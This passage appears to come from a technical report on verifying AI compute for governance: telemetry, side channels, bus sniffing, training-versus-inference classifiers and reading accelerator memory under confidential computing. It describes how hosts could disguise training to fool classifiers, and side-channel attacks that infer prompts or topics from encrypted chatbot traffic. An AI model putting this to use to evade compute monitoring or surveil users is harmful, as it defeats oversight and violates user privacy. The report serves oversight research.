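Petrie and Aarne consider power readings hard to falsify without physical changes to the machine. Counters give more detail, but like exported activations, they normally reach the verifier through the host's software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) examines what a verifier can measure when it trusts neither the host nor the accelerator. The verifier can give the chip a computational puzzle and time the solution, because a chip that is busy with something else tends to be slower. This gives a rough statistical sign of activity but doesn't show what the chip is computing.

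Reading detailed counters can also slow the work being measured. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a system called WAVE, which reads 24 counters for every kernel (a small program that runs on an accelerator). WAVE can tell families of inference work apart with 87–93% accuracy, but its profiling tool makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long, which no host would accept on a live service. Rahman and Tajdari instead take nine simple readings once a second, which doesn't measurably slow the machine.

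Much of the equipment for outside measurement was still missing in 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats sensors for power and similar signals as one layer of verification and taps on the links between chips as another. According to the paper, some devices for both layers still had to be designed or identified, as did tamper-proof enclosures for the sensors.

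### The same work for every text

A dense transformer uses all its weights for every token. Llama 3.1 70B performs about 140 billion multiplications and additions per token. Attention adds a smaller number that grows with the length of the text. The content of the text does not affect either number.

Suppose one user asks how to bake bread and another asks how to culture a pathogen. The questions are the same length in tokens, as are the answers. The accelerators launch the same kernels in the same order, multiply matrices of the same sizes and read the same 141 GB of weights for each new token. A verifier who logged every launch would get two identical logs, even though practically every number in the two residual streams differs. The verifier could work out the number of layers, the width and the number of tokens from either log, but could not tell which log came from the pathogen question.

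Petrie and Aarne suggest that a developer could describe a computation in full before running it. They say this would suit a fixed number of inference steps with a dense network, because the sequence of operations doesn't depend on the data. This also limits what the verifier can learn, since a log that matches a list of operations written before the text arrives cannot contain anything about the text.

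Events let a verifier learn much more about the shape of a computation than about its content. Knowing the shape is still useful when a company keeps its architecture secret, although estimates of it are rougher than they first look.

### Estimating a model from the length of a step

Take a verifier who knows that a host uses four H100 accelerators for a model and who has measured 12 milliseconds per step. Because each step reads practically all the weights, its length limits how large they can be. Petrie and Aarne put the memory speed of an H100 at about 3 TB a second. In one step the four chips can therefore read at most

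4 × 3 TB/s × 0.012 s = 0.144 TB, or 144 GB

Llama 3.1 70B, with its 141 GB of weights, would leave 3 GB for the key-value cache of a conversation of about 9,000 tokens, which is a plausible length. The match looks convincing, but other models fit just as well:

| Candidate | Weights read per step | Bytes per weight | Data read per step | Memory the weights occupy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.6 billion | 2 | 141 GB | 141 GB |
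| Dense model with 8-bit weights | 144 billion | 1 | 144 GB | 144 GB |
| Dense model with 4-bit weights | 288 billion | 0.5 | 144 GB | 144 GB |
| Sparse model with 150 billion weights | 72 billion | 2 | 144 GB | 300 GB |
| Dense model on software that reaches 60% of the memory's speed | 43 billion | 2 | 86 GB | 86 GB |

The sparse model in the table, also called a mixture of experts, has layers with many small feed-forward blocks (the experts) instead of one large one. A router in each of these layers picks a few experts for each token, so the machine reads only part of the weights.

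Counting operations would narrow the list by separating the dense models, since the one with 8-bit weights needs about 290 billion operations per token and Llama needs about 140 billion. But it wouldn't separate Llama from the sparse model, which needs almost the same number. The sparse model takes up twice as much memory as Llama, but inference engines such as vLLM usually reserve most of the free memory for the cache in advance, so the counter for memory in use would read nearly full with either model.

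Other users also distort the estimate. A server normally handles many conversations in each step, reading the weights once for all of them but a separate cache for each. With 32 conversations of 4,000 tokens, a server running Llama 3.1 70B would have to read 42 GB of cache on top of the weights, and the step would take about 15 milliseconds. A verifier who didn't know about the other users would conclude that the model had 91 billion weights. Handling 32 conversations also takes 32 times as many operations as handling one.

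The most reliable result is an upper limit on how much data the chips read in a step. Four such chips cannot have read more than 144 GB in 12 milliseconds, so they were not running a dense model with 100 billion weights at 2 bytes each, which total 200 GB. To calculate this limit, the verifier still needs to know how many chips took part and how long a step lasts, which is not always the time between two tokens.

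Every operation uses energy, so a power trace also limits how much hidden computation could have run. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on that amount, though the bound doesn't show what kind of computation ran.

### When the work depends on the text

Several features of real services make some texts take more work than others. The simplest is length, because a model needs roughly twice as long for twice as many tokens, and the number of tokens can depend on something private. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study that reviews earlier research on such leaks, describes an attack in which Zhang and colleagues used the total response time to infer which language a model was translating into.

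Many services speed up generation with speculative decoding. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. Easy passages come out faster because the large model accepts more of the draft. Carlini and Nasr used these differences in speed to tell prompts apart over a network. Speculative decoding also changes the estimate above. If the large model accepts three tokens per step on average, a token every 12 milliseconds means each step takes 36 milliseconds.

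Hosts also save time by keeping the key-value cache of text they have already processed, so the answer starts sooner when a new prompt begins with the same text. McDonald and Bar Or cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which a user of a shared server could send a guess, time the response and learn whether anyone else had recently sent similar text. Models that accept images have a comparable leak. *Shape and Substance* (2026) examines models that cut a picture into a grid of tiles that depends on its proportions, so a wide picture can require a different amount of work from a square one. An ordinary program on the same computer may be able to detect the difference in the processor's counters.

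All of these leaks concern the model's input or output text. A verifier who is the user already has that text, so it learns almost nothing about the internal state from them. The leaks are more useful to a verifier watching other people's conversations.

Expert routing depends on the residual stream inside each layer, so a verifier who can see which experts run sees a coarse summary of the activations. If a layer has 256 experts and uses 8 for each token, there are about 410 trillion possible selections in that layer, while Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. Some selections are more likely than others, but the selections across dozens of layers can still be enough to identify a token. *MoEcho* (2025) identifies four side channels (unintended signals that leak data) that track when and where experts run, and uses them to recover users' inputs and the model's responses on ordinary processors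 and accelerators.

Those experiments used open models on local laboratory servers. On a busy service, one step handles tokens from many users, and those tokens may together use most of the experts in a layer. The verifier would then see that an expert had run but not for which user. It would also need to know what each expert's activity looks like from outside, which requires practice on the same model or a description from the host.

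Power depends on the data as well. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews measurements of this effect. In one experiment on an Nvidia A100, multiplying large matrices of random numbers drew 67% more power on average than multiplying matrices with fixed values, and was about 4% slower. In other experiments, power changed by nearly 40% depending on the numbers, while the average running time stayed constant to the microsecond. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggests that bit flips cause the difference, because circuits use energy when a bit changes from 0 to 1 or back, and random numbers make more bits change.

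Comparing random numbers with constant ones is an extreme case, though. The activations for two ordinary sentences are both irregular, so the difference in power should be much smaller. A meter on the supply cable also measures only the combined power of billions of operations for everyone in the batch. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites stronger attacks that recovered architectures and weights from physical signals. But weights stay the same between runs, so an attacker can measure them repeatedly and average out the noise. Each version of the residual stream lasts a fraction of a millisecond, and an attacker can measure it again only if the same input runs again under the same conditions.

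### What crosses the bus

A bus or network link can carry the model's data itself, in which case the limit on events doesn't apply. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on PCIe, the connection between a computer's main processor and its accelerator. The attack targets devices that companies sell with a private model inside. A buyer can open the device and place a commercial bus analyser between the two chips.

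The researchers recorded the traffic while the device classified a single image. From that recording they reconstructed the whole model, including its layers, settings and weights, in 5 to 17 minutes. They did this for three image classifiers on three of Nvidia's consumer graphics cards. The copies were exactly as accurate as the originals in tests on 10,000 images.

To interpret the recorded traffic, the researchers first had to run models they already knew on the equipment and record the traffic those produced. A single image produced millions of packets, often out of order, and only 1–2% of them were useful. Nvidia had not documented the command format, and the packets did not include the type of any layer. From the known models, the researchers built a database of the command headers, which kernel belongs to which type of layer, and where a layer's settings appear in a command. The models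 they later copied were different from the ones they had practised on, but the method still required similar hardware and software. A verifier would presumably have to repeat at least some of this profiling when the host changed either.

A large language model's weights normally cross the bus only when the host loads the model. After that, the bus carries mainly commands and tokens, so a verifier who attached an analyser to a running server would have to wait for the next restart to see the weights.

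If traffic is encrypted, a verifier without the keys can observe only events, such as the transfer of about 141 GB at start-up, from which it could estimate the model's size. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's H100 can encrypt PCIe traffic as part of confidential computing with a single accelerator, although this adds delay. They also report that Nvidia had suggested encryption might be possible on NVLink, its faster link between accelerators, in the next generation of chips.

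The traffic between accelerators would be a better target than the PCIe bus during inference. When a host splits every layer over several chips, each chip computes part of the result, and the chips usually combine their parts twice per layer. For Llama 3.1 70B, that makes 160 exchanges per step, and each combined result is 16 KiB per token. Unless they are encrypted, the exchanges contain the model's additions to the residual stream. A verifier could count even encrypted exchanges and infer that the model has 80 layers, but would be less certain of its width, because a wide model with few users can produce exchanges of the same size as a narrow one with many. But this traffic often stays on links inside the server, which are much harder to reach than a network cable.

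### Topics of encrypted conversations

Network packets are the easiest signal to record, since anyone on the path between the user and the server can capture them. Services usually encrypt them, but common encryption adds only a fixed amount to each message's length. When a chatbot sends its answer token by token, an observer can therefore measure the length of each token and the pause before it.

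McDonald and Bar Or tested whether this is enough to recognise a topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, inserted extra spaces at random so that the providers could not answer from a cache, and recorded the encrypted replies. Then they trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering conversations and tested them on 20 unseen versions of the question.

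Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the target conversations with few false alarms. Nearly half the conversations were on the target topic, so guessing would score about 46%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored over 97%. The paper's summary gives this figure as over 98%, but its detailed results support that for at most 13 models. Scores were 82–84% for Google's Gemini models, which send many tokens at once, and lower for Amazon's.

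Packet sizes, which reflect the length of the words, revealed more than timing, which reflects the behaviour of the machine. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the best classifier reached 98.6% from packet sizes alone and 76.7% from timing alone.

McDonald and Bar Or project that, for 17 of the models, an observer could find 5–20% of conversations about money laundering without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic. This figure is less secure because they had only 11,716 unrelated questions on which to test for false alarms. A classifier that raised none on those questions could still have a true false-alarm rate of about one in 3,900. In 10,000 ordinary conversations, that would mean two or three false alarms, compared with at most 0.2 correct detections. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that the figure is an extrapolation and that real traffic may differ.

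OpenAI and Microsoft began adding text of random length to each message after the researchers warned the providers. This lowered the score on a Microsoft-hosted model from 97.5% to 92.9%. *NetEcho* (2025) reports recovering both prompts and answers from encrypted traffic, with an average success rate of 95%. It covers seven real deployments and concludes that the existing defences are ineffective.

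In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested whether network traffic reveals which model is answering, what sort of prompt it received, and what task a group of cooperating models is working on. For the first two tests, they sent 60 prompts to each of 10 open models 100 times, which gave 60,000 conversations. A classifier identified the model correctly 97.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing. It also sorted prompts into six categories, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7% accuracy, against 17% for guessing. For the groups of models, it identified the task with up to 90.7% accuracy.

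The 97.7% result looks useful to a verifier who wants to know which model a host is running, but it depends on a closed list. The classifier was trained on labelled recordings of every candidate and had no "none of these" option. The models also differed in ways that affect speed, including size, which ranged from 3 to 14 billion weights. The host's hardware and software affect speed too, so a verifier would need recordings of the candidates on equipment like the host's. If the verifier tried to identify topics instead, it would be monitoring the host's customers, which raises a privacy problem that most checks on a model do not.

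### Telling training from inference

Some proposed agreements would limit the training of large models but allow their use, so a verifier would want to know which a machine is doing. Events are well suited to telling the two apart because training and inference follow different steps. Inference only runs the model forwards. Training also runs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and then an optimiser update, which changes the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp found the update particularly easy to recognise. The accelerator's power drops briefly during this step, probably because memory speed limits it.

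Petrie and Aarne described in 2025 how such a classifier might work without changes to the developer's software. It would look at clock cycles, power, memory use and communication between chips, and perhaps infer something more abstract, such as whether the machine is doing reinforcement learning. Because it would rely on typical patterns, they expected it to raise false alarms and miss violations, depending on its settings. A developer whose permitted work set off an alarm might not want to disclose that work to prove it was permitted. They suggested that the developer could instead show the verifier a small, harmless example that triggers the same alarm. The verifier could also keep old records and run them through each improved version of the classifier to find violations that earlier versions had missed. They reported no error rates, and called for a dataset of permitted and forbidden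 workloads to measure them.

Several groups published such measurements in 2026, including Rahman and Tajdari, who recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200. They took nine readings, including power, temperature, memory in use and clock speeds. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, found 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other runs. At that rate, a verifier that checked 10,000 accelerators once would get about 306 false alarms if none of them was training. The method also relies on readings that the host cannot alter, and Rahman and Tajdari say that protecting the readings would take special hardware.

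Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that dependence by clamping a current probe around the supply cable of one H200 accelerator. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. On models it had not been trained on, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The probe works without the host's software, but someone has to attach and guard it, so the host must at least let the verifier in.

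Both results come from classifiers that learned from examples of training. Petrie and Aarne expected that a host could alter forbidden work until a classifier no longer flagged it. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests with disguised training, accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43% and 87%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach on an H200 with the same kind of probe. He recorded only the permitted work (idling and two phases of inference) and had the monitor flag anything that looked different. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of five-second windows while the model was generating text and 0.1% while the chip was idle. The monitor raised an alarm only after three flags in five windows. It caught all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had placed among the inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm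 in 8.8 hours. One false alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but at that rate a site with 10,000 accelerators would have over 1,100 an hour.

The monitor failed when the recordings that taught it what normal work looks like left out idle periods. When Kimpson left these periods out altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, which any verifier would notice. When he used them only to set the alarm threshold, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 periods of training and never raised an alarm. A verifier can detect this second failure by running some training on purpose. The working monitor flagged all of it, and the broken one flagged 0.17%. To make the recordings, the verifier needs temporary access to the host's machines and an honest account of what they are running.

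Putting a probe on every accelerator would be a large installation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, ask whether one power meter for a whole site could detect training instead. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, and the site's power rises and falls with this cycle. The cycle's timing drifts, so the researchers used a sonar method that tracks a tone as its frequency changes. With only two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, at a 1% false-alarm rate. A verifier who tested every five minutes would therefore have about three false alarms a day, so the researchers also combine the results over a whole day.

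All the power traces in that study were simulated, including those for inference, which the method had to distinguish from training. The method detects a regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle can also trigger it. The two probe studies measured real current, but from a single accelerator. Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, and Gargiulo and Kulp's largest had 21 billion.

None of these studies lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training runs, although it has become a major part of how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and then the optimiser adjusts the weights. Generating the answers is inference, and a company can do it on separate accelerators that may never run a backward pass or an optimiser update. To classify those accelerators correctly, a verifier would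 have to find out whether the answers go to customers or back into training. It cannot tell this from the current the accelerators draw.

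## Reading accelerator memory from outside the host's software

A device that reads accelerator memory obtains the model's internal values directly, unlike a power meter or traffic tap. Several parts of an ordinary server can already reach that memory, but the host or the chip's maker controls most of them, so a verifier would usually need permission from one of the two.

### Where a reader could sit

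| Position | What it could read | Who must install or authorise it | How its readings could be false | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | main memory, and accelerator memory over the bus | whoever controls the machine's start-up | that party loads an altered hypervisor | in use for main memory |
| Network card or plug-in card using DMA | regions of accelerator memory that the host's software has opened | the host, for the card and for each region | a component on the way to the card alters the data | in use for moving data, only proposed for verification |
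| Management processor on the chip | all of accelerator memory | the chip's maker, which signs the firmware | someone gets altered firmware past the signature check | processors in use, verification firmware only proposed |
| Logic in the memory stack | whatever that stack stores | the makers of the memory and the chip | someone tampers with the stack or its output | proposed |
| Interlock | everything that enters or leaves the accelerator | the host, and the chip's maker if it is built in | the host finds a physical way around it | proposed |

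A hypervisor is a program that runs beneath the operating system and divides a computer into virtual machines. Software at that level can read a virtual machine's memory without help from any program inside it. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces this technique to 2003, and researchers now have standard tools for it. These tools read main memory, which holds the prompts and answers but little of the model's internal state.

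A hypervisor can also access the accelerator. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University explain that an H100 in its ordinary mode exposes its memory through windows on the PCIe bus, so the machine's administrators can read and change that memory freely. If an AI company rents its machines, the cloud provider may be able to read the model's memory without asking the company, and a verifier would need the provider's cooperation instead of the company's. If the company owns the machines, it also controls the hypervisor.

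A network card, or a card in a spare PCIe slot, can read accelerator memory by direct memory access (DMA). Nvidia's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* describes a driver module that lets certain network adapters read and write this memory directly, without a copy through main memory. But the card depends on the host's software for every region it reads. According to Nvidia's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA*, a driver on the host fixes the pages in place and then programs the card with their addresses. The pages typically belong to the program that requests the transfer, and Nvidia requires that program to register them. A verifier's card in a standard server would therefore read only the memory the host chose to expose, which might not include anything of interest.

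Petrie and Aarne think a verifier's card could be practical to install. The trays of Nvidia's NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators, have eight drive slots, some of which may be free. Amazon has already replaced the network card in its own version of the rack. But they warn that a sophisticated host might falsify the readings, which pass through several components before they reach the card.

Using the processors already on the chip would avoid that route. An Nvidia accelerator reportedly contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors besides the units that run the model. Some of them form the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip and can reach its memory controllers. New firmware could let it read the accelerator's memory on machines already in service, but the chip accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first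 part of the series that includes Petrie and Aarne's report, leaves to future research whether such processors are capable and secure enough for this job. A verifier would also have to trust Nvidia, because outsiders can't easily inspect what firmware on a proprietary chip does.

Accelerator memory comes in stacks of chips with little or no programmable logic, although Samsung and other memory makers are trying to add some for efficiency. Petrie and Aarne suggest that such logic could take snapshots of memory and recheck a random fraction of the accelerator's calculations. Since all leading accelerators use this kind of memory, one design might work for accelerators from several makers. But an H100 spreads its data over five stacks, so the verifier would have to combine readings from all of them.

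### The interlock

A host can send a card on a side branch of the bus different data from what the accelerator uses. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. A small processor, which they call the guarantee processor, would read and check what passes through. A sealed enclosure around the equipment would either reveal tampering or respond to it by permanently disabling the accelerator. The slightly earlier *flex HEGs memo* (2024), on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also lists an "accelerator interlock".

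An interlock's readings are hard to falsify because the accelerator has to work with the same data. If the host sent harmless data through the interlock, the accelerator would compute harmless results. An interlock also requires little knowledge of the chip's internals, so the chipmaker would have to disclose less.

What an interlock could read depends on where it sits. An H100 exchanges about 3 TB a second with its own memory, 900 GB a second with other accelerators over NVLink and 128 GB a second over PCIe. Every weight and cache entry would pass through an interlock between the chip and its memory, but the interlock would have to keep up with 3 TB a second. Petrie and Aarne estimate that just encrypting data at that rate would take computing power equal to about 11% of the H100's. An interlock in the network card would be much easier to add to existing servers. But if Llama 3.1 70B runs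 on four chips in one server, the network card carries little more than prompts and answers. The card could read the rest of the model's state by DMA, with the same weaknesses as any other card that does this.

The verifier might not receive any internal state from this equipment. In the proposal, the guarantee processor can check the data locally and issue a signed certificate that the host has followed a rule. This protects the developer's secrets, but a verifier who wanted to apply a probe to activations would first have to get it approved and installed there.

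When Petrie and Aarne published the design in April 2025, the prototype they mentioned measured only power. They estimated that chips with a built-in version would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer began work. They therefore favour add-on parts for existing servers.

### A copy that spans a hundred steps

A reader also has to be fast enough. Take Llama 3.1 70B on four H100s, which need about 12 milliseconds for each step. Each chip has 80 GB of memory and a PCIe link that carries about 64 GB a second in one direction, half of the two-way figure above. A full copy of one chip's memory takes at least

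80 GB ÷ 64 GB/s = 1.25 s

The model completes about 104 steps during the copy, so the copy's first and last bytes come from steps about a hundred tokens apart.

This doesn't affect the copied weights. The copied cache is correct for the older tokens but has gaps in the last hundred. A worse problem arises if a conversation ends during the copy, because the software may give its space to another conversation and the copy then mixes the two. The copy misses almost all of the residual stream, since more than 8,000 versions of it are written and overwritten in 1.25 seconds.

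Pausing the chips would give a clean copy, but all four have to stop at the same point because each holds part of every layer. One pause a minute would reduce the host's capacity by about 2%, which the host might accept, but a pause after every step would make the service about a hundred times slower. Even a clean copy would contain at most one complete version of the residual stream for each token in progress. A passive card can't stop the chips, so the verifier would need help from whoever can.

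Reading small regions takes far less time:

| Data on one of the four chips | Size | Minimum time over the link | Minimum time to copy within the chip's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole memory | 80 GB | 1.25 s | no room for a copy |
| Weights | about 35 GB | 0.55 s | 24 ms, if there is room |
| Cache of a 9,000-token conversation | 0.74 GB | 12 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Cache entries for one new token | 80 KiB | 1.3 µs | under 0.1 µs |
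| One version of the residual stream | 16 KiB | 0.3 µs | under 0.1 µs |

These figures leave out the delay in starting each transfer, which would take up most of the time for the smallest ones. In this example, each version of the residual stream lasts about 150 microseconds (µs), which is ample time to copy it over the link. Copying all 80 versions for 32 simultaneous conversations would use about 3 GB a second, a small part of the link's capacity.

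A card on the bus must know where to read and when. Inference engines often record all the kernels of a step and submit them as one unit, so the card gets no signal when a layer ends. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) recommends this practice because it saves time. The card could read the same address repeatedly and keep whatever had changed, but it would sometimes read a vector that was only partly written.

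Copying the chosen vector within the chip would solve the timing problem. The chip would duplicate the vector in spare memory as soon as a layer finished, and the slower link could collect it later. The link can carry all 80 versions of the vector for one token in about 20 microseconds. IBM's plug-in can save activations at the right moment, but it runs inside the engine. The management processors look like the best candidates outside the host's software, but the verifier would have to ask Nvidia for new firmware that can detect the end of a layer, and would still need to know the host's memory layout.

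### Numbers that never reach memory

Even a perfect memory reader would miss the full table of attention weights, because the chip usually doesn't write it out. FlashAttention, a widely used method that Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, computes attention without storing that table.

For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the table would have 64 million entries per attention head. At 2 bytes per entry, the 64 heads of Llama 3.1 70B would need about 8 GB for a single layer. The chip would also spend a lot of time writing the table to memory and reading it back.

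FlashAttention avoids the table by loading small blocks of queries, keys and values into the working memory on the chip. Suppose a token attends to three tokens. The exponentials of its scores are 1, 2 and 5, and the values are the single numbers 8, 4 and 0. The textbook method adds up the exponentials, gets 8, and turns them into shares of 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8:

(1/8 × 8) + (2/8 × 4) + (5/8 × 0) = 2

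FlashAttention keeps two running totals instead:

| After token | Sum of exponentials | Sum of exponentials times values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 |

At the end, the chip divides 16 by 8, also gets 2, and writes only that result to accelerator memory. It never calculates the shares 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8, so they can't be copied. (The real method also rescales both totals along the way to keep the exponentials from growing too large.)

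A verifier who wants to know whether a head attended to a planted instruction can recompute the head's attention shares from the query and the stored keys. But the query disappears almost as fast as the residual stream, so the verifier would need the residual stream at that layer or a replay of the whole run.

Other results may stay on the chip too. Engines merge several operations into one kernel so that intermediate numbers don't have to pass through memory. The H100 has a 50 MB cache between its computing units and its memory, and a 16 KiB vector can stay in that cache until the next layer overwrites it. A read over the bus normally goes through the cache and gets the current version. Logic in the memory stack sees only what the cache writes out to memory, so some versions of the residual stream might never reach it.

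### What confidential computing encrypts and blocks

All of this assumes that the host leaves the memory open to other devices. Confidential computing blocks their access. Chip makers developed it to keep cloud providers from reading their customers' data, and it blocks a verifier in the same way.

On an H100, the protection starts with a virtual machine whose main memory the processor encrypts. The Nvidia driver inside that virtual machine and the accelerator agree on a secret, from which they derive their encryption keys. A firewall blocks the host from accessing a protected region that takes up most of the accelerator's memory. Gu and colleagues tested the part of the firewall that guards the chip's control registers by reading about four million addresses from the host's side. In ordinary mode, 7.94% returned a non-zero value, compared with only 0.02% in confidential mode, where nearly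 all the others returned zero.

The chip encrypts all data before it leaves the protected region, then places it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory, where the virtual machine collects and decrypts it. A third-party card could read this buffer but not decrypt its contents, because only the virtual machine and the accelerator hold the keys. It can't read the protected region at all. The design treats a card reading for an agreed verifier the same as one reading for a thief. The system also wipes memory before releasing it, which removes leftovers like the images and text that Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016) recovered from older graphics cards in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*.

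Researchers disagree about whether newer chips also encrypt the data inside accelerator memory. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the weights as unencrypted behind an access control, both on Hopper, the H100's generation, and on its successor Blackwell, because encrypting them would slow every read. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) also describes the H100's memory as unencrypted, but it describes memory on the B100, a Blackwell chip, as encrypted, although the researchers had no B100 to test. Asad and Grunseid likewise describe the data in the memory of a B200, another Blackwell chip, as encrypted, but they measured speed and did not audit security. If the chip encrypts data on its way to memory, logic in the memory stack could not read it without the keys.

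Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic, which H100s leave unencrypted even when several of them work together in a protected group. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, found that a well-configured B200 server lost about 1–3% of its inference speed, while poor configurations lost 30–40%. Since the slowdown can be this small, a host has little technical reason to leave the protection off.

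The protection also slows any authorised reader that uses the standard path. Asad and Grunseid measured protected copies between the main processor and a B200 at about 10 GB a second. The speed is limited because a single processor core does the encryption for each accelerator. At that speed, 80 GB takes 8 seconds, or about 670 steps of the running example, and the B200's usable 183 GB takes 18 seconds. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) also reports that this path reduces performance by a larger proportion on Blackwell than on Hopper. Confidential mode also disables Nvidia's kernel profiling, so the verifier loses some detailed event data.

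### How the same hardware could admit a verifier

Attestation lets an outsider check which software a protected machine has loaded. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each accelerator during manufacture. When the chip starts, it takes cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware and settings, and signs a report containing them with a key derived from its identity. As Gu and colleagues describe, the checking party follows a chain of certificates back to Nvidia and checks with Nvidia's servers that none has been revoked. It then compares up to 64 fingerprints with Nvidia's reference values. The main processor signs a similar report about the software in the virtual machine.

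With both statements, a verifier can confirm that a genuine accelerator started with known firmware and that the virtual machine started with known software. The verifier learns nothing about activations, and it learns which model is running only if the attested software checks the weights it loads.

The verifier and the host could agree on a reader program to run inside the virtual machine. Because the virtual machine holds the keys to the accelerator, the program could copy chosen activations and encrypt them for the verifier. Attestation would show that the host had loaded the agreed program unaltered. The host would still have to run it, and both sides would have to inspect it beforehand.

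Another possibility is to use the GPU System Processor, which already exports protected data. Gu and colleagues counted 453 times during one virtual machine's lifetime that this processor encrypted a small piece of protected memory and copied it out at the driver's request. Nvidia could in principle add a separate key for a verifier, who could then receive selected regions of memory that the host could not read or alter in transit. Gu and colleagues do not propose this, and it would require new firmware signed by Nvidia.

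A verifier's card might also gain access through Trusted I/O, a set of standards under which a virtual machine checks a device's identity and firmware before letting it use private memory. Neither Hopper nor Blackwell supported Trusted I/O as of version 590 of Nvidia's driver, although Linux began adding support in February 2026. The standards mainly cover the main processor's memory, so reading the accelerator's memory would require further changes. Petrie and Aarne think Nvidia may need to relax its block on other devices anyway, to make confidential computing efficient across many servers.

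Researchers have published attacks on confidential-computing hardware. Some are physical, which is a particular concern when the party being examined keeps the machines in its own building.

### RealmEye

RealmEye, which Qu and colleagues described in August 2026, is something close to an agreed reader for a protected virtual machine. It is built for Arm's confidential-computing system, where a small piece of trusted firmware manages the protected virtual machines. The hypervisor can't read that firmware or the virtual machines' memory. RealmEye runs in the firmware, so it doesn't require installing anything in the virtual machine.

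The virtual machine's owner starts a scan by sending a request, which the hypervisor passes to the firmware the next time it resumes the virtual machine. The firmware scans the memory before resuming the machine, so nothing can change during the scan and the reading is consistent. The firmware then encrypts the result, and the hypervisor relays it to the owner without being able to read it.

In another mode, the firmware sets the scan times itself, so that a dishonest hypervisor cannot warn malicious software inside the virtual machine that a scan is coming. This would be just as useful to a verifier, because a host that knows when an inspection will happen can prepare for it.

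RealmEye found a process that a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's activity) had concealed from the virtual machine's own tools. It also detected that the rootkit had altered two of the operating system's functions. Reading 8 bytes took about 1,061 processor cycles, and listing 50 processes took about 1.16 million. A single command took about 502 microseconds even if it read only one register, more than three times as long as one version of the residual stream lasts in the running example. At 8 bytes a time, reading 16 KiB would take another 2.2 million cycles, or 0.7 milliseconds on a 3 GHz processor. But all of these tests ran on Arm's simulator, which doesn't model the processor's caches, and no commercial hardware with this system was available. The figures are therefore only a guide to how long operations take relative to each other.

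RealmEye depends on consent at several points. The owner of the virtual machine requests the scans and holds the key to the results. Someone has to install the modified firmware, and the hypervisor can refuse to relay requests or to run the virtual machine. RealmEye is designed for an owner who wants to find intruders, but a verifier may be examining the owner. The verifier would then need its own key, and the firmware would have to scan even if the owner objected.

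The RealmEye prototype also reads only main memory, not accelerator memory, though Qu and colleagues cite other projects that extend Arm's protection to accelerators. Each full scan returns just 16 bytes, containing the number of processes and a status code. A verifier who wanted activations would need a different memory reader running in the same place.

### What "without cooperation" can still mean

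Installing a device requires more cooperation from the host at the start, but the host then no longer has to select and send activations for every check, so it has fewer chances to send false ones. It still has to keep the device connected and run the model on machines that have one. With a DMA card, the host must also keep opening the right regions of memory and either leave confidential computing off or configure it to admit the card. An interlock in a sealed enclosure would depend least on the host's continued cooperation, but nobody has yet shown that one works.

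Parties other than the host could give some of the permission. A cloud provider could allow a reader in its hypervisor if its customer had not turned on confidential computing. Nvidia could sign firmware for its management processors, and a government could require such firmware in chips sold in its country. The model's developer might then have no say, but the verifier would depend on the provider, the manufacturer or the law. A verifier without permission from anyone would have to exploit a security flaw, and would lose access as soon as the manufacturer fixed it.

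None of these permissions requires the host to explain what is in the memory. If a host admitted the device, left the encryption off and disclosed nothing else, the verifier would have up to 80 GB of unlabelled numbers from each chip.

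## Finding the model in raw memory

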